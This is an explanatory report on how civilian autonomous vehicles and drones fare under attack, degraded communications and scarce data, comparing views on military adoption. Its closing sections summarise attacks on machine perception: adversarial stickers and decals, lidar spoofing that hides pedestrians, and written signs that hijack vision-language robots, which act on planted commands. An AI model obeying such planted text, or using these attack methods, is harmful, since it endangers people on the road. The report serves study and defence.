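# How autonomous systems built for civilian use perform under attack, degraded conditions and scarce data

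## What autonomous systems rely on, and what harsh conditions take away

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for some period without a person directing each action. Civilian examples include robotaxis, delivery drones and warehouse robots. Companies mostly run them where satellite signals arrive, the phone network works, somebody has already mapped the ground, and few people nearby want the machine to fail. War zones and disaster areas lack some or all of these conditions. DSIAC, an information centre of the US Defense Department, says commercial machines work in controlled surroundings inside a geofence (a boundary set in software), while military ones face changing light, unexpected flight dynamics and adversaries that nobody can model precisely.

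How much an autonomous system loses in harsh conditions depends on what it relies on, and much of that is easy to overlook in everyday use.

### One robotaxi trip, layer by layer

Engineers split automated driving into steps in which the car senses its surroundings, locates itself, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and follows it by steering and braking. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has publicly described each step, but outsiders have checked only parts of its account.

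Cameras detect colours and lettering, lidar measures shape and distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the overlap between these sensors as a safety measure. In its account of the newest hardware, Waymo (2026) adds that lidar and radar compensate when a camera's view is restricted, and that microphones can often detect a siren before the emergency vehicle is visible.

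Sensing needs lit, legible signs and signals from the outside world. It also needs data, because the software recognises objects only after engineers have trained it on many recordings of them. Waymo (2020) gives the example of the Fashion District of Los Angeles, where hundreds of mannequins outside the shops could be mistaken for pedestrians about to cross. The company's mapping cars record such oddities early, which gives engineers time to prepare the software for them.

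The car cannot rely on satellite positioning alone to locate itself, because reception worsens between tall buildings and in tunnels. It therefore matches live sensor readings against a detailed map. Waymo says the car also has two inertial measurement systems that cross-check each other. Inertial navigation calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation, but its error grows over time.

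To make the map, Waymo staff drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while lidar records the scene in three dimensions. The company then adds speed limits, lane lines and signal positions, and a team tests the map before the fleet receives it. Waymo calls the map a "prior", meaning a first estimate that live sensing can correct. The car therefore depends less on satellites, and more on somebody having driven the street beforehand and on the street still looking roughly the same. When a car detects a change in the road, it reports the change to the operations centre and the other cars, which requires a mobile connection.

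Prediction also relies on other people obeying the traffic rules. At a junction, the map shows that the driver on the cross street has a stop sign, so the software can expect that driver to stop. If the sensors then measure a car going too fast to stop, the software reacts. Waymo has also shown one of its cars yielding to somebody driving the wrong way down a one-way street. These cases are exceptions because drivers usually obey the rules, and a company cannot install a backup for when they don't.

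Next the software proposes a path, and a separate onboard check compares it with physical limits and traffic law. When the scene is ambiguous, the car can request remote assistance from staff who provide information but don't drive it continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 such staff on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. The typical one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad. This ratio of staff to cars works while requests arrive at different times, but many arrived together during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

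How much the cars rely on these people is disputed. Waymo's reply in a set of company letters to Senator Edward Markey (2026) stated that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers and can reject advice it judges unsafe. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often staff intervene. It also cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign out, although the car was supposed to refuse that sort of advice. The safety engineer Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of the car and assistant should be judged together. That seems right for harsh conditions in particular, because a lost link leaves the car without its assistant.

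Waymo (2021) wrote that its cars need no cell signal to operate, and gave San Francisco's Broadway Tunnel as the example. But a tunnel interrupts the signal only briefly, and on a mapped road. For longer losses of contact, the company's stated fallback is for the car to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

Steering and braking depend least on anything outside the car. The car carries backups for both, its critical systems have independent power sources, and a second computer can bring it to a safe stop if the first one fails. Steering and braking still need a charged battery and a road surface that grips.

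### Layers and autonomy as functions

These layers are functions and need not be separate pieces of software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that takes in sensor data, forecasts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's path, with smaller versions running in the vehicle. The links between layers matter under stress because an error in one can affect the next. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a survey of 237 papers, point out that perception feeds straight into planning and control with little human oversight, so an error in the first layer can grow by the time it reaches the last. A check on the planned path should catch a bad plan. But if the sensors got the scene wrong, the plan may look sensible, and whether the check catches it depends on how far the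 check has its own sensing. Waymo lists independent collision-avoidance systems among its backups.

A machine can also be autonomous in some functions but not others. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the new United Nations rules for automated driving require the system to perform the whole driving task, which excludes choosing the destination and route. Similarly, one drone may navigate alone while a person chooses its task, and another may need a pilot until the last stretch, when software steers it to an object the pilot has picked. The label "autonomous" is therefore little help in predicting how a machine will cope without a radio link.

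### The operating domain

Every such machine comes with an operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain"), the stated conditions for which its makers designed it. The standard definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, covers limits of place, weather and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. In an August filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gives its intended domain as all road types and speed limits and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely.

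Regulators have made the concept central. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft calls for makers to describe geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The list includes other road users as traffic, not as people who might want the vehicle to fail.

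A domain describes the conditions a vehicle is designed for, but those conditions can change during a trip. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should therefore show that the vehicle works safely within its domain, detects when it has left it, and then reaches a safe state. A vehicle can also behave unsafely within its stated conditions. Waymo recalled as many as 3,791 driving systems in May 2026 because the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to records at NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator.

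### Robustness and resilience

Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions differ from those a system was designed for. Resilience means recovering a useful level of performance after losing it. The two call for different designs, although people often use the words interchangeably. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a fleet of drones that must survey every part of a dangerous area. The drones follow programmed routes and cannot communicate until they return to base.

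The planners divide the map into squares and give each square a probability that a drone gets across it. If a route crosses T squares with success probabilities p₁ to p_T, and the dangers are independent, the chance of completing the route is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Small risks add up quickly. A route of 100 squares, each with a 0.1% chance of loss, succeeds about 90% of the time.

The paper then compares three plans. The efficient plan gives each drone its own part of the area, so the mission succeeds only if every drone returns. The robust plan sends every drone over the whole area, by routes that differ in order and timing, so a single returning drone is enough. The resilient plan starts like the efficient one, but the surviving drones go out again to cover whatever is missing. Suppose there are four drones and each has a 70% chance of coming back under either of the first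 two plans. This assumption favors the robust plan, because its longer routes would make each drone less likely to return. The efficient plan succeeds with probability 0.7⁴, about 24%. The robust plan fails only if all four drones are lost, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3⁴, about 99%.

On the artificial risk map that Gaiewski and colleagues used, the resilient plan performed best, followed by the robust plan and then the efficient one. But the resilient plan takes longer because the crew must recharge and reprogram the surviving machines, and some missions don't allow enough time for that.

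The 99% figure also assumes that the drones fail independently. If one event can stop all four at once, the figure falls back to 70%, because the extra drones add nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards they had counted as independent. The paper varies the routes partly for this reason, since a defender who knows the best route will prepare for it.

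### Four stresses

Harsh conditions come in four main kinds, and each affects more than one layer. An adversary is a person or organisation that chooses conditions to make the system fail, and changes them when the system adapts. Scarce data means that the system meets scenes its training did not cover; DSIAC's example is a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast. Communications degrade when links become slow, patchy or absent. Infrastructure is lost when power, signals, roads or satellite services stop working.

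| Layer | Main outside support | Adversary | Scarce data | Degraded communications | Lost infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Legible signs and signals, training data | Altered objects, false sensor signals | Unfamiliar objects misread | Little direct effect | Dark traffic lights, missing signs |
| Locating itself | Satellite signals, detailed maps | Jamming (drowning a signal in noise) and spoofing (a false signal accepted as real) | No map, or an old one | Map updates late or missing | Satellite service lost, landmarks gone |
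| Predicting others | Traffic rules that others obey | People who exploit the car's caution | Local habits absent from training | Little direct effect | Drivers improvise at dead signals |
| Planning | Maps, mobile data, remote staff | Deliberate obstruction, false instructions | Few examples of a good response | Advice late or absent | Usual routes closed |
| Acting | Charging, a sound road or clear air | Physical interference | Untested surfaces or loads | Serious only if a person is steering remotely | No charging, damaged roads |

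In practice the columns overlap. An adversary who jams a radio link also degrades communications, and an earthquake can knock out power and phone masts and fill the streets with objects missing from the system's training data.

### Why an adversary differs from bad weather

Bad weather can be worse than anything an opponent arranges. But a flood does not look for the roads where the software is weakest, and it does not move elsewhere once the company has fixed the fault. Engineers can therefore estimate how often a weather problem will arise and design to that frequency. Ordinary risk is built on this idea. It is the average loss over conditions as they occur:

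R = Σ p(s) × L(s)

Here, s is a situation the system may meet, p(s) is its probability, L(s) is the resulting loss (for example, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success), and Σ means adding up over all situations.

Adversarial risk replaces the loss in each situation with the worst loss an opponent can cause from there:

A = Σ p(s) × max L(s′), with s′ in M(s)

M(s), the opponent's means, is the set of situations the opponent can turn s into. It includes s itself, because the opponent may do nothing. The term max L(s′) is the largest loss in that set, so A can never be smaller than R.

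A delivery drone might land safely in every condition except one, which occurs by chance on 1 flight in 100. Its ordinary risk is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so it lands safely on 99% of flights. If an opponent can produce the bad condition on any flight, the worst case is failure every time, and adversarial risk is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1, even though the drone and its software are unchanged. If the opponent can reach only 30 flights in 100, adversarial risk is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 0.31.

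Testers can therefore infer very little from the 99% figure alone. If the failing condition is one no opponent can cause, such as a rare kind of storm, A stays at 0.01. To learn where a real system lies between 0.01 and 1, testers need to know which conditions make up the failing 1% and what it would take for someone to cause them.

The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that the opponent always finds the most damaging option, whereas real opponents have limited knowledge, money and time. But it is also optimistic because M(s) describes only what the opponent can do today, and an opponent who adapts will enlarge it.

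## Four views on whether civilian autonomy works under hostile conditions

Most people who write about military autonomy accept that a civilian system needs changes before it can work against an adversary, but they disagree about how large those changes are and who should make them. Investors and some defence writers want armed forces to buy commercial software and adapt it. Others argue that war lacks the conditions under which commercial AI succeeds. Ukrainian engineers automate one task at a time and keep retraining the software. The Pentagon's research agency says the security risks of such systems on a battlefield are still largely unknown.

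### Commercial first

Hsu and Kislovskiy (2025) make the investor's case in *The Commercial-First Future of Robotics & Autonomy in Defense*, from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that companies used to design each autonomous machine's hardware and software together, but heavy investment in self-driving cars turned sensors and robot computers into commodities, so machines now differ mostly in their software. That software has separate parts for perception, mapping, planning and control, and a company can reuse many of them in cars, drones and mining trucks. An army that commissions its own version may therefore be paying to develop software that already exists.

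Hsu and Kislovskiy's next reason is speed, because methods of fighting change quickly and startups survive by building, testing and releasing products faster than larger organisations. Their main example is Ukraine, which moved away from top-down procurement and let businesses do much of the research and development. They also want private companies to pay for research on technology that is not ready for use, such as legged robots and general-purpose models for controlling robots, while armed forces make clear what they would buy. The Pentagon's Grand Challenge, a prize contest for driverless vehicles, worked in a similar way, with university teams building the entries.

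Hsu and Kislovskiy name navigation without satellite signals as an exception. It is useful mainly for defence, so civilian customers give companies less reason to develop it.

*The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, turns this outlook into a purchasing plan for ground vehicles. Luber and Navas recommend that every military ground-autonomy programme start by evaluating commercial software and that the Pentagon stop buying ground vehicles with no autonomous functions. They also want at least 250 vehicles in each class now in production by the end of fiscal year 2028. As evidence that the technology is mature, they report that software from highway trucks also drove a military pickup, and that driverless haul trucks run continuously on private roads in the Permian Basin, an American oil region. Both examples show that the software can move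 to a new vehicle or route, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against an enemy.

Luber and Navas describe several problems with using civilian autonomy in combat. Many commercial systems assume a fixed or at least partly ordered world, whereas fighting leaves rubble and craters. Lidar and radar emit signals that an enemy can detect, so a crew may have to switch off sensors the vehicle needs to drive safely. Realistic combat data is scarce, and models often fail in rare situations, such as when an injured soldier is lying in the vehicle's path. In several field experiments, running a robot took more human effort than it saved, a problem they call "one robot, two soldiers".

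They propose giving hundreds of vehicles to pilot units, requiring developers to report every quarter on what went wrong, and then improving the software. On this view, an army that waits for a better system delays getting the experience that would improve it.

Several proponents of this view have a stake in it. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor. Luber worked on bids at the defence company Anduril and interned in the autonomy section of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office. His paper with Navas would give that office a larger role, though they wrote it for a university course and state that the views are their own. Forterra's *The Autonomy Triad* criticises the Pentagon for spending $2.8 billion on drones in fiscal year 2021 and only $241 million on unmanned ground vehicles. Forterra sells driving software for such vehicles, and the US Army had picked it as one of two companies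 to build prototype self-driving supply trucks.

Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, shares the enthusiasm for civilian innovators but sets a stricter standard for autonomy. He runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, and he calls a machine autonomous only if it can complete a mission without an operator, satellite positioning or any other outside data. By that definition, many products sold as autonomous are remote-controlled machines with extra features. Still, he thinks the necessary components are already commercially available. He blames slow adoption on institutions, which share too little data, provide too few test ranges and place too many restrictions on live trials.

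### War lacks what commercial AI needs

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, start from economics instead of engineering. Their argument has five premises.

1. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. "Prediction" here means filling in missing information from available data, so it covers recognising a pedestrian in an image as well as forecasting what the pedestrian will do.
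2. Prediction is only one part of a decision. A decision also needs data, judgment about which outcomes are worth having, and action. In the example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a popular version of the argument, software can predict rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.
3. When a product becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for instance, expands the market for butter. Cheap prediction therefore raises the value of good data and clear judgment.
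4. Machines can replace people when relevant data is plentiful and somebody can specify in advance what to do in each case. Firms such as Amazon, Uber and FedEx benefited from AI because they invested in data and chose carefully what to predict.
5. Armies in combat seldom have both. Their information is often missing or unreliable, and people disagree about aims and limits.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that greater use of AI makes people more important in war. The journal version, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), states the fifth premise more cautiously: good data and clear judgment "may not be present, or present to the same degree, in war". *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) attributes the difference to institutions, which support commercial AI in ways that may be absent in war. A robotaxi company has this kind of support, since traffic law largely defines correct driving and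 the company's cars can record the same streets every day.

The argument leaves room for a good deal of military automation. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by how much data exists and how easily people can define the judgment beforehand:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment defined in advance | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
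| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

The top right box is the dangerous one for an autonomous machine, which will pursue its precise goal even when thin data has produced a wrong prediction, for example by firing on civilians or friendly troops. Logistics sits in the safer box to the left because peacetime bureaucracy keeps it orderly. Goldfarb and Lindsay do not say where a supply truck under fire belongs. Its goal is still clear, but if the road has changed and the sensors are unreliable, the truck has arguably moved to the right column.

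The argument so far would hold even if the enemy ignored the software, but Goldfarb and Lindsay also claim that "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". If an army's advantage depends on its data and judgment, an opponent gains by attacking them directly. It can corrupt the data from which the software learns, spread disinformation, or adopt tactics that the training data doesn't contain. To attack judgment, it can present morally controversial targets, stir up disagreement among allies, or challenge the rules under which the army uses force.

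New tactics increase M(s) in the formula for adversarial risk. The formula leaves out the effect of corrupted training data, which changes the machine itself and therefore the losses L(s). For these reasons Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt the common forecast of fast, decisive robotic wars. They think wars between AI-enabled forces could drag on without a clear result.

Their paper also discloses that Goldfarb is chief data scientist at a programme for science startups, some of which hope to serve the defence industry. That interest does not obviously favour a sceptical conclusion.

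Similar concerns appear in more recent work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a critique of the idea that war is entirely calculable, arguing that this idea puts efficiency above all else. *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, urges officers to lead the shift to AI and unmanned systems, but warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

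### Narrow functions, retrained in the field

Ukraine's armed forces want to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has many more of them. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's report for the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews. She found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Ukrainian companies instead automate separate functions, such as recognising vehicles in video or steering a drone over the last stretch to its target (terminal guidance). Interviewees said autonomous navigation had increased successful strikes severalfold.

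The companies sell many of these functions as modules. A module is typically smaller than a bar of soap and consists of a chip with software and sometimes a camera. The same module can go into different drones or onto a ground vehicle, and engineers can replace the recognition software without redesigning the machine. But fitting one such kit to a new type of drone requires manual adjustment and takes from several weeks to a month.

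Developers also prefer small models trained for one purpose, which run on cheap onboard chips and can be retrained quickly when conditions change. In 2022 a team that later joined the defence ministry trained software to follow Russian columns, using footage from fixed roadside cameras. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads in most areas, and the footage and models lost much of their value. The team had to start again with drone video, in which the angles, resolution and apparent size of objects were different. It found that several specialised models analysed this video more accurately than a single general one.

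Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, has a short retraining cycle. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates all its listening stations remotely. The enemy still changes the problem, as Goldfarb and Lindsay expect, but the defenders plan to retrain the system each time. This makes the speed of retraining as important as the accuracy of any one version. The method depends on people who can gather and label new examples and, in Zvook's case, on a working connection to the stations.

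Bondar interviewed manufacturers as well as officials, so much of the evidence comes from companies with products to sell. CSIS says the work had no direct sponsor. It also reports that the separate functions had not yet been combined into one autonomous process, that people still made the decisions to attack, and that Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled autonomous navigation on the ground.

Ukraine's defence AI chief, Tsvok, wants to go beyond narrow automation to a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

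### Test first

*SABER*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claims that evidence on this question is missing. Developers have worked hard on distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, but deliberate attack is a separate problem. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that somebody who controls a model's input can manipulate the result. Later work added attacks that corrupt training data, use physical patches to make a model misread an object, or steal the model.

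But researchers usually test these attacks in simulation or in physical settings that are far more controlled than a battlefield. According to DARPA, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and the US military has only a limited ability to check the AI systems it has deployed. DARPA therefore considers the operational security risks "largely unknown", and is building a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

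An "unknown" risk could be small or large. DARPA does not call for a halt to deployment, and the systems it plans to assess could enter service within one to three years. The agency has no product to sell, but its account of the gap also justifies its programme.

### Where the views fit together

Ukrainian practice gives some support to both the optimists and the sceptics. As Hsu and Kislovskiy would expect, Ukrainian developers rely on civilian work, including open-source autopilot and image-recognition software. Foreign companies can also get data in Ukraine that Luber and Navas say is scarce. In May 2026, after meeting the head of the American software company Palantir, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that partners could train their models on real data from a modern war, according to The Insider.

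A finished product is less useful to a military if the supplier doesn't adapt it. Ukrainian forces fly many Mavic drones from the Chinese company DJI but cannot directly influence how DJI develops them. The American maker Skydio had to rework its drones after Russian jamming defeated an older model. A military buyer may therefore need a close relationship with the engineers as much as their software.

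Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument also fits much of what Ukraine does. In terminal guidance, a person makes the judgment by choosing the target, and the software only has to track it. The people who label footage and retrain models are doing the extra human work that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected automated prediction to create. They also expected junior soldiers to need the skills to reprogram systems when unforeseen problems arose. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, likewise reports that AI has made drone strikes more accurate and that human judgment remains crucial.

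The views also overlap on ground vehicles. Luber and Navas propose supply as one of the main uses, and Goldfarb and Lindsay consider logistics the task most suitable for automation. Luber and Navas also agree with DARPA that trust should come from performance in realistic conditions.

The views conflict partly over timing. Luber and Navas want large purchases now, with testing in the units that receive the vehicles. They suggest the US southern border as one proving ground, where vehicles would meet rough terrain but probably few of the attacks that concern DARPA. Goncharuk and CSIS also disagree directly about what is holding autonomy back. Goncharuk says the main obstacles are institutional, while CSIS says the technology has not reached the required level.

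### The questions on which they part

Beneath these disagreements are four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. Do attacks on machine perception work in the field? If most of them fail outside the laboratory, commercial software needs less protection than its critics suppose. If they work reliably, an opponent has a practical way to do what Goldfarb and Lindsay predict.
2. Can machines do without satellites, radio links and infrastructure? Goncharuk says the components exist. Hsu and Kislovskiy accept that civilian buyers have little need for one of them, and CSIS describes substitutes for particular functions but no machine that handles a whole combat mission alone.
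3. Is a small amount of data enough? Luber and Navas say ground vehicles will struggle without large, labelled datasets from combat-like settings. Ukrainian developers get results from small datasets, but some of these are selections from a large military collection, which a country at peace would not have.
4. Do tests in safe surroundings predict performance in hostile ones? Luber and Navas treat success on highways and industrial roads as a sign that the technology is ready. DARPA doubts that controlled experiments reveal how dangerous attacks would be in the field. Controlled tests could also exaggerate the danger, since an attack that works in a laboratory may fail amid smoke and mud.

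## Do attacks on machine perception work outside the laboratory?

Some attacks on machine perception work outside the laboratory, though less often than in laboratory tests. Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h, and stickers have reliably stopped one production car from recognising a stop sign. But most published sticker attacks failed when researchers tried them on production cars. Researchers also tricked a self-driving vehicle into a crash, but it was a research model moving at 5 km/h or less.

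Attackers can fool machine perception in several ways. They can compute a pattern that a particular model misreads, shine false signals into a lidar, hold up a written instruction for a model that can read, or disguise an object. These methods need different skills and equipment, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

### How an adversarial example arises

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a learned model misreads it. During training, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers, θ, to reduce its loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

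maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with no part of δ larger than ε

Here x is the original image, y is the correct answer, δ is the change, and ε is the most the attacker may change any one pixel. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, and moves it by ε in that direction:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

The symbol ∇ₓL, the gradient, stands for how quickly the loss rises as each pixel changes.

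A toy classifier with two features shows the effect. Suppose it measures how red a shape is (r) and how irregular its outline is (i), each from 0 to 1. It computes the score s = 3r − 2i − 0.5 and reports a stop sign if s is above zero. A stop sign with r = 0.6 and i = 0.5 scores 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier identifies it correctly. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 makes the sign less red (r = 0.5) and its outline more irregular (i = 0.6). The score falls to 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. Under a common loss function, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), the loss rises from 0.55 to 0.80.

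The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If dirt happens to raise both features by 0.1, the score rises to 0.4 and the classifier still works. The gap between the effects of deliberate and accidental changes widens as the number of features grows. Images have a great many features, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail against a tiny deliberate change. With 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, changing every feature by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.5, while random changes of the same size typically move it by only about 0.016.

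On a street, the attacker cannot edit the camera's pixels and has to alter the scene instead. The alteration must keep working as the vehicle approaches and the light changes, so the attacker looks for a pattern that raises the average loss over many views:

maximise E[L(θ, t(x + δ), y)], with t drawn from T

T is a collection of possible angles, distances and lighting conditions, t is one of them, and E means the average. A pattern designed to work on average across these conditions is weaker from any single viewpoint than one designed for that viewpoint alone.

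Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied decals on vehicle roofs seen from above. The designs are further constrained because a printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, flat roof space is limited, and the camera blurs fine detail. In their set-up one pixel covered 5.6 cm, so a decal two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across.

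### Printed patterns on real vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system under real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reported a less alarming result from a broader test. The researchers took four recent car models from leading brands in the United States and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from them.

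Car makers keep their recognition software secret, so the team rebuilt three published attacks and designed the stickers to fool two publicly available models as stand-ins. Such an attack works only if it transfers, meaning a pattern built to fool one model also fools another. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and stand-in model. The team tested each combination three times on a car park roof, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph.

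The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. They worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an occasional success, since an attack that works one time in ten has about a 73% chance of failing three times in a row.

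The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had fooled an unnamed commercial car with it. One of the two successes came from the method with the lowest rate, 18.9%. An attacker who knows nothing about the target car is therefore mostly guessing. But production cars are easy to buy or rent, and an attacker who has the same model can keep trying attacks until one works.

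Evidence is weaker for attacks on systems that view objects from the air. Shrestha and colleagues compared their decals with control patterns of the same size and found that much of the apparent success against object detectors came from having any pattern on the roof. After they subtracted this effect, the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points against any of four detectors in simulation. It was more effective against some segmentation models, which label an image pixel by pixel.

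One paper's test with printed decals found no sign that the attack carried over into the physical world, but it couldn't rule this out, because the results were compatible with any success rate up to 13.3%, including the 12.1% found in simulation. Other overhead tests cited in the paper disagree. Two found the attack much harder or much weaker in physical form, while another reported that patches on and around real cars did work.

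Researchers often test patterns meant to cover a whole vehicle on small models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used patterns printed on 1:24 scale model cars, roughly 20 cm long. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but the team projected its patterns onto 3D-printed scenes and had too few samples to calculate the usual accuracy measure reliably. These experiments show that a pattern can still work when printed or projected and captured by a real camera, but they don't test the effects of mud, glare and the distances at which a full-sized vehicle would be seen.

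### False lidar returns

A lidar detects objects from reflections of its own laser pulses, so an attacker can send it false reflections to make it detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that false reflections are hard to recognise because they arrive through the same physical channel as genuine ones, and that the attacker never has to touch the sensor.

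For years, researchers tested lidar spoofing attacks indoors or on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested them on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025. Their roadside equipment tracked an approaching car from up to 110 metres away. The car had a lidar on its roof but was not driving itself, and a pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane.

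In tests on one recent lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. According to the paper, that is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian there could hardly stop in time.

Another lidar had pulse fingerprinting, which helps the sensor recognise its own reflections. Manufacturers introduced it to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but it also hinders attackers. A modified attack still hid the pedestrian every time at distances above 40 metres. Its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres, but that figure means very little because the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time at this range without an attack.

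The team then attacked a research vehicle that detected obstacles by lidar and was driven by Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no interference, but drove into it under attack, at no more than 5 km/h, a speed the team chose to avoid damage. In a separate run at up to 15 km/h, a false wall made the vehicle stop for as long as the attack continued. The false wall worked only because the lidar scanned in a predictable pattern. Recent lidars vary their timing at random, which defeats this kind of attack.

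The fast test showed that a lidar can fail to detect a pedestrian, and the slow test showed that driving software can act on such an error. Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that the two together would cause a crash at high speed, but they couldn't try this at their test site. They also say that their equipment is expensive, that they assumed a flat, straight road, and that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures.

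False lidar returns can also make a vehicle miscalculate its position. The attack in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) targets robots that follow a fixed route, such as autonomous buses, and locate themselves by lidar alone. Waymo's cars would probably be harder to attack this way because they also have inertial sensors.

### Signs that give instructions

Some newer robots use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, such as a plan for what to do next. Engineers like them because they may cope better with scenes missing from the training data. But the text these models can read includes messages from strangers as well as road signs.

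In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed written commands in a robot's view, using a search program to choose the commands' wording and appearance. In simulation, the best attacks misled a system that tracks objects from the air in 95.5% of attempts, a driving system in 81.8% and a drone's emergency-landing system in 72.8%. On a physical robotic vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%. However, the vehicle was a miniature in a hallway, according to The Drive's *research shows how self driving ai can be hijacked* (2026).

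The Decoder reports that the model in the physical test detected the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but judged it safe to continue because of the sign. The error was in the decision, so extra sensors would probably not have helped.

A handwritten order does not always fool a driving model. In one example, a model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but obeyed the same word in slightly different colours. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model and can send the model queries beforehand. Software that only detects objects is immune to this attack because it does not treat text as an instruction. Developers who need a language model could try to stop text in the scene from reaching the part of the system that issues commands, but the car still has to obey genuine road signs.

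### Tyres on a tank, and DARPA's statement

Ukrainian drone operators say tyres on top of a tank can disrupt computer vision, according to CSIS's *Closing the Loop*. That seems to contradict DARPA's statement that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, since a battlefield is such a setting.

The operators and DARPA are mostly talking about different kinds of attack. DARPA means attacks such as the adversarial patch, whose designer uses the target model, or a stand-in for it, to search for a pattern that exploits the model's weaknesses. Soldiers who put tyres on a tank change its outline until it no longer resembles the tanks in the training images, and they need no model or computer to do it.

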